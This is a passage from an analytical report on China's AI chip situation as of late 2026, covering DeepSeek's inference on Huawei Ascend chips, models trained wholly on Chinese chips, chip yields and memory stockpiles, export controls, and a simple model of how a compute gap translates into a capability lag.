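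V4.1-Flash suits chips with limited memory. The main part of its record of earlier text takes up 890 bytes per token, compared with 70 kilobytes in V3, so a million tokens need less than one gigabyte instead of 70. High-bandwidth memory is one of the coalition's chokepoints, so needing less of it per user partly gets around the restriction. The model also uses 8 billion parameters per token when processing input and 16 billion when generating output, which saves a lot of computation for agents because they read far more than they write.

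DeepSeek also published operating figures from its Ascend service. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. Half of the users got the first token of their answer within 277 milliseconds, and the model then wrote 138 tokens a second. At off-peak prices, each chip brought in about 118 yuan, or $17.60, an hour (Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*).

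According to *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026), these figures cover only two hours on 1 December, which DeepSeek chose. The very short wait probably depends on reusing saved records, because an agent resends mostly the same text with each request. The $17.60 is revenue, and DeepSeek did not give the corresponding cost. But that revenue is almost nine times the $2 an hour DeepSeek once assumed for renting an H800, so the service could be profitable even if a Huawei chip cost several times as much to run.

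DeepSeek says the Ascend service handles large volumes of traffic for V4.1-Flash. That traffic could still come from a minority of its users, and DeepInfer also runs on Nvidia chips.

A much larger move may follow. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report that TechNode (2026) summarises. The timing depends on how many chips Huawei can make. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* says the site could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, though DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek would use the chips for inference and had no current plans to train on them. If the sources are right, then in September 2026, more than a year after the failed run, DeepSeek either still did not trust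 Huawei's chips for training or had enough Nvidia chips to train on.

### What had left Nvidia by December 2026

For DeepSeek's models, only inference had clearly begun to move off Nvidia chips. Outsiders had shown that supervised post-training of V4-Pro works on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei's claim about Flash suggests that DeepSeek had also done some training on them. There is no good evidence that DeepSeek had pre-trained any of its leading models on Ascend chips.

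Even so, moving inference to Huawei chips helps with training. Suppose a company has 20,000 Nvidia chips and uses 15,000 of them to serve users. If Huawei chips take over half of that work, the number of Nvidia chips free for research and training rises from 5,000 to 12,500. The company can then train two and a half times as much without importing more chips or training on Chinese ones. The gain happens only once, and it shrinks if the number of users grows faster than Huawei's deliveries.

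Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. They argue that the two companies need each other, since DeepSeek can't buy enough chips and Huawei has no leading AI lab of its own to prove that its chips work. Serving users takes so many chips that their forecast could come true even if DeepSeek used Huawei chips only for inference. DeepSeek would then still depend on a shrinking stock of Nvidia hardware, or on smuggled and rented chips, to pre-train each new model.

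## Models trained wholly on Chinese chips, and how many such chips China can make

DeepSeek apparently still needs Nvidia chips for pre-training, but four other Chinese developers say they have each pre-trained a large model on Chinese chips alone. These models are the closest test of what Chinese labs could do without any Nvidia chips, but an imperfect one, because many "Chinese" AI chips contain Taiwanese dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) and South Korean memory.

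### Four models

| | Pangu Ultra MoE | LongCat-2.0 | Xing4.1-Preview | Seed-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Huawei | Meituan | China Telecom | ByteDance |
| Announced | May 2025 | June 2026 | November 2026 | Claim reported in December 2026 |
| Chinese chips used | About 6,000 Ascend chips, probably the 910B | Reportedly 50,000, probably the Ascend 910C | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Not named |
| Stages | All | All | All | Pre-training only |
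| Total parameters | 718 billion | 1.6 trillion | 285 billion | – |
| Active parameters | 39 billion | About 48 billion | 17 billion | – |
| Training tokens | – | Over 35 trillion | – | – |
| Estimated training compute, in FLOP | 3.5 × 10²⁴ if 15 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 to 3.1 × 10²⁴ if 15 to 30 trillion tokens | – |
| Who vouches for the claim | Huawei | Meituan | China Telecom and Huawei | ByteDance, according to state media |
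| Independent scores | – | – | SuperCLUE: 96.2 for agents, 73.3 for code | – |

Huawei's Pangu Team described its model in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), mainly to show that Huawei's chips could handle every stage of training. The company sells these chips, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

Meituan, a food-delivery company, has been adapting its work to Chinese chips since 2023, according to 王's *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练*. It released the model LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026, two weeks after Shen wrote that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips. Shen's (2026) *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* reported that the model was as large as DeepSeek's flagship. By the usual estimate, it also took about as much compute as V4-Pro. Meituan says in its model card, *LongCat-2.0*, that the training run never had to go back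 to an earlier saved copy. If so, Meituan avoided the kind of trouble that stopped DeepSeek's attempt on Ascend chips in 2025.

Meituan has not named the chip. According to xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, outsiders inferred that it was the Ascend 910C from clues such as 64 gigabytes of memory per die, and reports put the number of chips as high as 60,000.

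The figure of 50,000 chips fits badly with Meituan's other numbers. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) reports the company as saying that training ran at a little over a trillion tokens a day, which is about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP a day. Spread over 50,000 chips, that is 67 trillion operations a second per chip, less than a tenth of what a 910C can do. About 14,000 910Cs running at 30 per cent of their top speed would have been enough. When Meituan published the weights on 6 July, its announcement in 凤凰网科技's *美团开源万亿参数大模型LongCat-2.0，同步开放国产卡推理代码* (2026) called LongCat-2.0 the first trillion-parameter model to complete inference on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips, but did not repeat the claim about training. Either the chips ran very inefficiently, or Meituan had 50,000 chips in total and used only a fraction of them for the final run.

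China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, has documented its work best. Its laboratory's report, *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), describes the training system in enough detail for other engineers to copy it. Huawei has confirmed the 8,192 chips through its official account, as quoted in 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026), and China Telecom livestreamed its training control room in late November. It put the weights online that month and formally launched the model on 4 December, according to 谭 (2026), in *中国电信Xing4.1-Preview*. It has not said how many tokens it trained the model on.

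The claim about Seed-OSS has the least support. Chi and Xu report in the state-run *Global Times* that ByteDance confirmed the pre-training, but they don't name the chip or give the size or number of tokens.

### How far they trail models trained on Nvidia chips

In Huawei's own tests, Pangu Ultra MoE performed about as well as DeepSeek R1, which had come out four months earlier. Pangu scored 81.3 per cent to R1's 79.8 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 75.3 to 71.5 on GPQA Diamond, but was slightly behind on LiveCodeBench, at 64.3 to 65.9.

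Meituan reports that LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing software, compared with 58.6 for GPT-5.5. That would put it level with the best American models of two months earlier, but only on one test, of the kind of work Meituan had built the model for. By then the preview version was also among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, although developers there choose models partly by price.

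Training compute gives another rough estimate of how far behind LongCat-2.0 was. V4-Pro took about the same amount of training and scored 149.2 on Epoch AI's index. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus had passed that score by 1 April, so if LongCat is as good as V4-Pro, it was three months behind when it was released. The gap grew sixteen days later, when Moonshot released K3, which scored 157.3. At the frontier's usual 14 points a year, K3 was seven months ahead of V4-Pro.

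Xing4.1-Preview has outside scores from the Chinese testing organisation SuperCLUE. 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) reports that it came joint third for agent tasks in November, 0.4 points behind the leaders, and third for coding, ten points ahead of a July version of DeepSeek's V4-Flash. The leaders on the agent test scored 96.6, so the test can hardly separate the best models any more. Those leaders were the smaller Flash models of DeepSeek and Z.ai, not their flagships. Faisal's *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (2026) reports that China Telecom's own model card had no benchmark scores on 29 November.

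On agent tasks, Xing4.1-Preview may be only a month or two behind the best Chinese models trained on Nvidia chips. It is probably further behind in general ability, because it has 17 billion active parameters and K3 has 104 billion. If it were as good overall as V4-Pro, it would be eight months behind, but the gap may be longer because it is less than a fifth of V4-Pro's size. Nobody can estimate how far behind Seed-OSS is without knowing which model ByteDance meant.

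Models trained wholly on Chinese chips therefore lag other Chinese models by between about three months and eight months or more, in addition to China's lag behind the United States. These estimates cannot isolate the effect of the chips, because Meituan and China Telecom are newer to the field than DeepSeek or Alibaba and would probably have trailed them on Nvidia hardware too.

### What makes the training hard

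Each Huawei chip does less training work than the Nvidia H800s that DeepSeek used. Huawei trained Pangu on about 6,000 chips at 1.46 million tokens a second, or roughly 240 tokens a second per chip. DeepSeek trained V3, which has nearly the same number of active parameters, at about 1,540 tokens a second per chip. At Pangu's speed, training on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would have taken 117 days instead of 54, on almost three times as many chips. Part of the difference comes from DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic, which Huawei's chips of the time did not support.

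Huawei's first version used only 18.9 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed, and its engineers raised that to 30 per cent. They kept fewer intermediate results in memory, moved data while the chips were calculating, and merged small operations. The largest single gain came from fixing a delay in the ordinary processors, which had been handing out work too slowly to keep the AI chips busy.

According to *TeleChat to Xing4*, the 910C is also strong at multiplying large matrices but relatively weak at the simpler calculations between those multiplications and at fetching data from memory. China Telecom therefore changed the shape of its model. It compared a 60-layer design with one that had 45 layers and wider experts, which does more of its work in large multiplications. The wider design trained about 10 per cent faster, and China Telecom would have missed this gain if it had copied the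 proportions of a model built for Nvidia chips.

Its other large saving came from avoiding a pipeline of the kind DeepSeek used for V3, in which chips sit idle while they wait for another stage. In a simple pipeline, the share of time lost is

idle share = (stages − 1) / (batches + stages − 1)

With four stages and eight batches, chips are idle for 3/11 of the time, or 27 per cent. China Telecom removed the stages. Each chip stores part of the parameters and fetches the rest from its neighbours just before it needs them. This requires very fast links, which Huawei provides within each of its large multi-chip systems, so the engineers kept the constant exchange of parameters inside each system and sent only the corrections between systems. On a test cluster of 1,024 chips, the time per training step fell from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds.

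Small delays matter more in larger clusters, because every chip has to wait for the slowest. China Telecom reserved certain processor cores for training and moved background jobs elsewhere. This raised training speed by 1 or 2 per cent on 512 chips and by 5 to 10 per cent on 8,192.

China Telecom also lost more than four hours a day to faulty equipment at first, when its cluster was usable only 81.8 per cent of the time. The engineers found over 150 hidden faults before the cluster was handed over, and eventually got it working 99.1 per cent of the time, according to 云 (2026), in *国芯训国模，真交卷了*. 量子位 gives a lower figure of over 96 per cent, and adds that recovery from a fault used to take three hours and now takes minutes. Meituan says it reduced its daily fault rate by more than 70 per cent.

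Some of the hardest problems were in the software. Most experience of training large models is with Nvidia's CUDA, and China Telecom's engineers said that switching to a Chinese framework meant rebuilding that experience step by step. The Chinese market is also divided, so the state-backed FlagOS project, which tries to give all Chinese AI chips a common software layer, has to support 35 chips from 21 makers, according to Chi and Xu.

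Software errors can be hard to notice. China Telecom is now training a trillion-parameter model. At one point, this model predicted text better than the 285-billion-parameter model but did worse on tests. The engineers traced this to small differences between the arithmetic used in training and in inference. The smaller model had worked despite differences of around 1%, but for the larger one they had to go through the layers one at a time until the results agreed to within eight parts in a hundred million. Data that had caused no trouble in the smaller run also caused sudden jumps in the larger model's error.

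The China Telecom team said its 910Cs at first reached 60 per cent of the efficiency of Nvidia chips with the same nominal speed, and that tuning raised training efficiency to 93 per cent. The second figure must also be relative to Nvidia, since no large training run comes near 93 per cent of a chip's theoretical speed. That figure is the team's own, from a livestream, but the Shenzhen team that post-trained V4-Pro came similarly close to DeepSeek's efficiency on the H800. 量子位 also reports that by September 2026 Huawei counted more than 40 models trained from the start on its chips and software.

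### The chips compared

With the software largely under control, the main handicap is the hardware itself. These are approximate specifications, for calculations without the shortcut of skipping zeros:

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 series | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, trillion operations a second | 780 | About 500, if half the 8-bit speed | 989 | 2,250 |
| 8-bit floating-point speed | No built-in support | 1,000 | 1,979 | 4,500 |
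| Memory, gigabytes | 128 | 128 or 144 | 80 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 3.2 | 1.6 or 4.0 | 3.35 | 8 |
| Power of one chip, watts | – | – | 700 | Up to 1,400 |

The 910C is close to the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. The 910C has two dies in one package and more memory than the H100, but unlike the H100, it cannot double its speed by switching to 8-bit floating-point numbers. The B300 is nearly three times as fast as the 910C in 16-bit arithmetic.

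Huawei's 950 series adds the 8-bit formats that DeepSeek wanted, but its nominal speed in them is only about a quarter higher than the 910C's 16-bit speed. One version, the 950PR, has slow memory and suits reading long inputs. The other, the 950DT, has faster memory for training and generating text. Kumar and Sahu estimate that Nvidia's Blackwell chips have roughly three times the processing power of the Ascend 950. Based on the 8-bit figures, the B300 appears to have more than four times. Kumar and Sahu also say the 950 has overtaken the H20 in inference, so the weakened Nvidia chip that Washington once licensed for China no longer offers much that Huawei's chips don't.

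Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them, which uses more electricity. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that Huawei's system of 384 910C chips draws about 559 kilowatts and performs 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 145 kilowatts and performs 180 quadrillion. Huawei's system therefore uses about 2.3 times as much power for the same amount of arithmetic. China has plenty of electricity, so the higher power use adds to Huawei's customers' expenses more than it limits how much computing they can do.

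In September 2026 Huawei moved up the planned release of the training version of its Ascend 960 chip by three quarters, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). It had planned the chip for late 2027, with twice the speed of the Ascend 950. At the same event, Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

### Lithography, yield and memory

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, can't buy the ASML machines that print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Instead, it prints the finest layers in several passes on older machines that use light of a longer wavelength. Each extra pass takes time, and more dies come out faulty because the passes have to line up.

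Large dies suffer most. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is roughly

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90 per cent of phone chips measuring one square centimetre work, compared with 55 per cent of AI dies measuring six square centimetres. Doubling the defect rate lowers these yields to 82 and 30 per cent. A standard silicon wafer holds about 90 of the AI dies, and a 910C needs two working ones, so one wafer supplies about 25 chips at the lower defect rate and 13 at the higher.

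At the lower yield, making 600,000 910Cs a year would take about 3,700 wafers a month. SMIC can probably make that many with the 7-nanometre process it uses for the 910C, although phone makers want the same production lines. Kumar and Sahu put the yield of SMIC's next-generation 5-nanometre process at about 20 per cent, far too low for commercial production.

Huawei has used dies from TSMC as well as SMIC. Until late 2024, TSMC made Ascend dies for the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, which passed them to Huawei. The think tank CSIS estimated the total at more than two million, and SemiAnalysis at 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 of the single-die 910B and 1.05 million of the two-die 910C. The Canadian firm TechInsights took apart samples of the 910C in 2025 and found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

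The memory came from a stockpile too. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had bought 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, mainly from Samsung, before the American ban of December 2024. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile would supply about 1.6 million chips.

If LongCat-2.0 and Xing4.1-Preview were trained on 58,000 910Cs between them, those chips needed about 116,000 dies and 466,000 memory stacks, or around 4 per cent of each stockpile. Meituan and China Telecom could therefore have trained their models entirely on chips made with TSMC dies and Korean memory, and nothing they have published rules that out. Their work shows that a Chinese lab can train without Nvidia chips, but not that it could do so if the coalition had also kept dies and memory out of China.

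China can't replace the stockpiles in the same way. At the rate SemiAnalysis estimated for 2025, the TSMC dies would last a little over two years. SMIC can make more dies, so memory is likely to become the tighter limit. SemiAnalysis expected ChangXin Memory Technologies to make about two million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026, enough for only 250,000 910Cs. That may have been optimistic, because no Chinese company was yet making such memory in volume in late November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026).

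Huawei nevertheless ships chips with what it calls its own high-bandwidth memory, but does not say who makes it. A Chinese supplier may be further along than it admits, or Huawei may be assembling stacks from memory dies it bought earlier. How many chips Huawei can make in 2027 depends largely on which explanation is correct.

### Output in 2025 and 2026

A 910C has 0.79 times the 16-bit speed of an H100 (780/989). The table applies that factor to every chip, so it overstates the totals that include chips weaker than the 910C.

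| Period | Source | What the figure counts | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Kessler, to Congress in June 2025 | Huawei's capacity for Ascend chips | At most 200,000 | At most 160,000 |
| 2025 | SemiAnalysis | All Ascend chips | About 805,000 | Up to 640,000 |
| 2026 | Bloomberg's sources, September 2025 | Huawei's plan for the 910C | About 600,000 | About 470,000 |
| 2026 | Bloomberg's sources, September 2025 | Huawei's plan for all Ascend dies | Up to 1.6 million dies, or 800,000 two-die chips | Up to 630,000 |
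| January to June 2026 | IDC | AI chips other than GPUs shipped in China, all makers | 1.016 million | Up to 800,000 |

The two estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. A low figure helped Kessler argue that his bureau's rules were working. He also spoke of production capacity, which may leave out chips assembled from stockpiled TSMC dies, while SemiAnalysis tried to count everything. Bloomberg's figures imply about 300,000 910Cs for 2025, because Huawei planned to roughly double its output of that chip.

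The market research firm IDC counted 2.008 million AI chips shipped to customers in China in the first half of 2026. 量子位 cites this figure, as do Chi and Xu in the *Global Times*. Of these chips, 1.016 million were not GPUs. They include chips from Huawei and Cambricon and other specialised designs. Their number grew by nearly 80 per cent in a year, which implies about 565,000 in the first half of 2025. The other 992,000 were GPUs, which include Nvidia's chips and those of Chinese makers such as Moore Threads, so some of them belong in the Chinese total too. But many of the chips IDC counts are small ones for inference, each worth far less than a 910C.

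Nvidia's output has to be worked out from its revenue. It earned $107.6 billion from data centres in the quarter it reported in November 2026. At $40,000 for each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment, that is 2.7 million chips. If all were as fast as a B300, worth about 2.3 H100s, the quarter's sales came to

2.7 million × 2.3 ≈ 6.2 million H100 equivalents

China's non-GPU chips came to half of 800,000, or 400,000 H100 equivalents a quarter, which is about 6 per cent of Nvidia's sales. If each Nvidia chip and its equipment cost $60,000 instead, the share would be about 10 per cent. The periods don't match exactly, because IDC's half-year ended in June and Nvidia's sales were growing, but a few months' difference can't explain a gap this large. In December 2025 McGuire, the former American official, estimated Huawei's output alone at about 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power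 for 2025 and 4 per cent for 2026. Counting chips from Google, Amazon and AMD would make China's share of world output smaller still.

Even so, 400,000 H100 equivalents are far more than one model needs for training. On paper, one quarter's Chinese output could complete a dozen training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. The 50,000 chips attributed to Meituan could complete one such run in about 14 weeks if they were 910Cs running at 30 per cent of top speed, but LongCat-2.0 used a tenth of that compute. Chinese-made chips are scarce because companies use most of them to serve users and run experiments. When MiniMax released its M4 model in December, its founder scored it 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power.

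### Whether exclusion sped up Chinese chipmaking

Kumar and Sahu report that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from under 10 per cent in 2020 to 41 per cent in 2025, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from over 95 per cent to under 60 per cent. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expected the two companies to dominate that market. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, in Tom's Hardware, cites analysts who forecast that share. Critics of the controls say such figures prove that Washington has built up Nvidia's competitors.

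Market share is a poor measure of how many chips China can make. If Nvidia can't sell in China, Chinese makers will have the whole market however few chips they produce. Some of the chips counted in the 41 per cent also contain dies made by TSMC. The growth in IDC's count is better evidence, because the number of chips rose by nearly 80 per cent in a year, which is a real increase wherever their parts came from.

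Controls on chips increase demand for Chinese chips, while controls on chipmaking tools limit how many China can make. The chip controls give Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia. Meituan, China Telecom and DeepSeek have spent years of engineers' time making Chinese chips work, and much of the resulting software is now public. They would have had little commercial reason to do this if they could have bought as many H100s as they wanted. Critics of the chip controls are right about this effect, although Beijing's pressure on companies to avoid the H20 and H200 had the same effect.

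Denying China chipmaking tools makes each Chinese chip harder to produce. TSMC began mass production at 5 nanometres in 2020, using ASML machines that SMIC can't buy. If those machines raised SMIC's 5-nanometre yield from 20 to 60 per cent, SMIC could make three times as many chips from the same number of wafers, and those chips would be better than the 910C. Without the restrictions, Huawei could also have kept ordering chips from TSMC and buying Korean memory.

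Memory makers fit this reply less well. ChangXin could still buy American tools in September 2025, yet more than a year later China wasn't making high-bandwidth memory in volume, so access to tools isn't enough to produce it quickly. YMTC, which makes storage memory, has been on the Entity List since December 2022. Downing reports that both companies had a record year in 2026. Exclusion evidently didn't cripple YMTC, but we can't tell from its sales how much more it would have made with American equipment.

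Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rule, and would have gone on subsidising SMIC and the memory makers even without export controls. With unrestricted access to chipmaking tools, these companies would probably be well ahead of where they are now in manufacturing. Chinese chip designers and their software would probably be further behind, because their customers would have stayed with Nvidia.

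The claim that exclusion sped up Chinese chipmaking is therefore best supported for design, software and demand, and weakest for production. To hold back Chinese production as much as possible, a coalition would sell China finished chips but refuse it chipmaking tools, as some supporters of Nvidia's sales propose. But it would then be supplying the compute that the restrictions were meant to deny.

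## Whether the chip restrictions caused the lag

In 2026 the best Chinese models were about six months behind the American frontier, and most of the companies that built them were short of chips. The shortage may not have caused the lag, since Chinese companies also have less money than their American rivals and were already behind in 2022. American restrictions are also not the only cause of the shortage, because Beijing refused H200s for half a year.

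### The cases compared

| Model | Source of chips | Legal status under American rules | Estimated pre-training compute, in FLOP | What the shortage visibly limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 2,048 H800s | Legal when bought, before October 2023 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Size of the cluster and speed of its links |
| Qwen4-Max | Probably Nvidia stock, partly leased abroad | Legal until November 2026 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ if 36 trillion tokens | Research, because serving users took most of the chips |
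| Kimi K3 | Rented Nvidia chips | Renting abroad legal until November 2026; chips in China disputed | 1.0 to 2.3 × 10²⁵ | New subscriptions |
| GLM-5 | Probably Nvidia, some of it rented | Shipments to Z.ai restricted from January 2025, renting legal | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | Nothing clear before the delay of GLM-5.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Probably Nvidia | Legal if old H800s, illegal if Blackwells | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Service at launch |
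| LongCat-2.0 | Chinese, probably Ascend 910C | Chinese chips, possibly with restricted foreign parts | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Nothing reported |
| Xing4.1-Preview | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Chinese chips, possibly with restricted foreign parts | 1.5 to 3.1 × 10²⁴ if 15 to 30 trillion tokens | Hours of training lost to faults |
| MiniMax M4 | Several makes, including Huawei and T-Head | Not known | 1.2 to 1.8 × 10²⁵ if 30 to 45 trillion tokens | Memory and trial-and-error training |

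By these estimates, none of the models took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Yet no company in the table is known to have abandoned a final training run because it had too few chips. DeepSeek's 2025 run failed because the company was trying Ascend chips at Beijing's urging, even though it still had Nvidia chips. The shortage mostly affected work before and after the final run, such as experiments, post-training and serving users.

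American labs may not use vastly more compute for their final training runs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes post-training, and a reply there points out that the largest Claude models could still have taken more, because the disclosure covers only "most" models. Even so, a Chinese lab that uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model is closer to the leaders than the old threshold of 10²⁶ suggested.

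### MiniMax M4

MiniMax released M4, a model with 2.74 trillion parameters (66 billion active), on 3 December 2026 and was unusually direct about its shortage of chips. Its announcement included the statement that "persistent compute constraints make training ultra-large models extra difficult". According to Chi and Xu, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, called limited computing power the biggest constraint on M4. He also promised a stronger version soon.

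High-bandwidth memory was a particular problem. The model keeps a record of earlier text, and MiniMax cut this record to a quarter of its previous size per token and moved most of it to solid-state drives, which are slower but much cheaper. While one layer is calculating, the system predicts which parts of the record the next layer will need and fetches them, so the chip doesn't have to wait. MiniMax reports that a Huawei 950DT running M4 produces three times as much output as Nvidia's GB300 running Kimi K3.1, with half the memory and 13 per cent of the computing power. The two chips were running different models, so most of the advantage could come from M4's design.

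Better serving also speeds up trial-and-error training. MiniMax spent the equivalent of 20 per cent of M4's pre-training compute on such training. It plans to raise the share to 50 per cent, and the model was still improving with more of it, according to *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* (有机大橘子, 2026). If M4 was pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens, the increase would take about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than all of DeepSeek V3's pre-training. MiniMax therefore had an obvious use for more chips.

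Yan has an incentive to blame hardware for his model's faults, since MiniMax is a listed company and its previous flagship, M3, did badly. Chips were probably not M3's only problem. After it failed, MiniMax narrowed its goals, put the whole company to work on language models and rebuilt about 80 per cent of its infrastructure within a year, according to 凤凰网's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事* (2026). This reorganisation contributed a lot to the recovery. M4 now ties with Kimi K3.1 Pro for first place among open models on the Artificial Analysis index, behind eleven closed models.

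### The head start, money and talent

The American lead began before the restrictions. In 2022 the United States already led in models, chips, capital and talent, according to The Information's *Why America's AI Dream Is Failing to Launch*. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, five months after the first chip rule, so it must have done much of the work before the rule could have any effect. Chinese models took 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, the longest lag Epoch AI has measured, and Chinese companies could legally buy H800s for several of those months.

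The lag then fell to its lowest point in January 2025, more than a year after the 2023 rule that banned H800 sales. If each new rule had lengthened the lag immediately, the low point would have come before the ban. But companies keep using chips they already have, so the rise to seven months by November 2025 could be a late effect of the 2023 rule, or of the halt in H20 sales in spring 2025. It could also be chance, since only a few models determine the lag at any date.

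A shortage of money is a more serious rival explanation for the lag. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the about $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. It blames the Chinese labs' lack of compute on both export controls and a shortage of capital.

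France is a useful comparison because its companies can buy any Nvidia chip but have far less money than American ones. Mistral, the leading French developer, released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, about a week after Alibaba released Qwen3. In a December 2025 version of its index, Epoch AI gives Mistral Medium 3 a score of 134.9 and Qwen3 a score of 139.4. Mistral's score has a wide margin of error, but even the top of its range, 136.5, is below Qwen3's score. Unrestricted access to chips evidently isn't enough to put a lab at the frontier, and Chinese labs might well have trailed without any restrictions.

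Within China, though, the richest lab has not had the best model. Moonshot is a start-up, yet its Kimi K3 came slightly closer to the frontier than Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max had two months earlier. Moonshot could rent the chips it needed, so its smaller budget didn't stop it from training one very good model. Money matters more for running many experiments at once and serving many users.

The evidence on talent is thinner. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that many Chinese researchers move to American labs for higher salaries, talented colleagues and much more compute. If he is right, shortages of money and chips cause part of the talent gap.

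A better test of skill is to compare models trained with about the same amount of compute. Alibaba released an improved Qwen3 in July 2025, and OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, 11 days later. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's model took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's took 4.9 × 10²⁴. Alibaba's scored 145.3 and OpenAI's scored 139.6. OpenAI's model was small and not its best, and Alibaba may have trained on American models' outputs. But if Chinese engineers were much less skilled, their model should have scored lower.

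A lab can also use extra compute poorly. Elon Musk's xAI, then a newcomer, trained Grok 3 with about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a hundred times as much as DeepSeek V3 took. Grok 3 scored 138.7, about two points above the version of V3 that DeepSeek released a month later. At the pace the frontier was then moving, that was a gain of about two months on DeepSeek.

Weak enforcement can explain why the lag is short, but not why it exists. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute. Some of the evidence comes from trade statistics. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

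### From a compute gap to a lag

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much a shortage of compute should delay a country. Suppose Chinese labs train with a fraction f of the compute that frontier labs use. Better algorithms let everyone get more out of each FLOP, so engineers speak of effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If the frontier's effective compute grows g-fold a year, then Chinese labs today have as much as the frontier had when it was f times its present size. That was

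lag in years = ln(1/f) / ln(g)

ago, where ln is the natural logarithm. *Compute & Hardware* gives older growth rates of four- to fivefold a year for training compute and a doubling of algorithmic efficiency every eight months, or nearly threefold a year. With 4.5-fold and threefold growth, g is 13.5. A country with a quarter of the frontier's compute would then be about six months behind, and one with a tenth would be about 11 months behind.

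The lag depends only on f and g, so it stays constant as long as they do, even though the gap in the number of chips keeps growing. Lasting exclusion requires f to fall year after year. If f halves every year and g is 13.5, the lag grows by about three months a year.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why a follower can keep matching old models without ever catching up with the leader. As chips and algorithms improve, the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls, which they call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements also let anyone with a fixed budget train a better model, which they call the performance effect. By the time a small lab can afford to reproduce last year's best model, a large lab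 has used the same savings to build a better one.

If a task has a performance ceiling, as reading handwritten digits does, the leader gains little from further improvement and everyone else eventually catches up. The gap widens if the leader raises its spending faster than the others.

The model also assumes that new algorithms reach all labs at once. Pilz and colleagues doubt this, since OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Ideas now spread mainly through leaks, through researchers changing jobs, or because two labs find the same method separately. If Chinese algorithms are only a fraction a as efficient as American ones, the formula becomes

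lag in years = ln(1/(f × a)) / ln(g)

In 2024, DeepSeek's founder thought that Chinese labs needed four times as much compute to get the same results. That would add six months to the lag. The disadvantage may not have shrunk since, because American labs can also use what Chinese labs publish.

### China's share of compute

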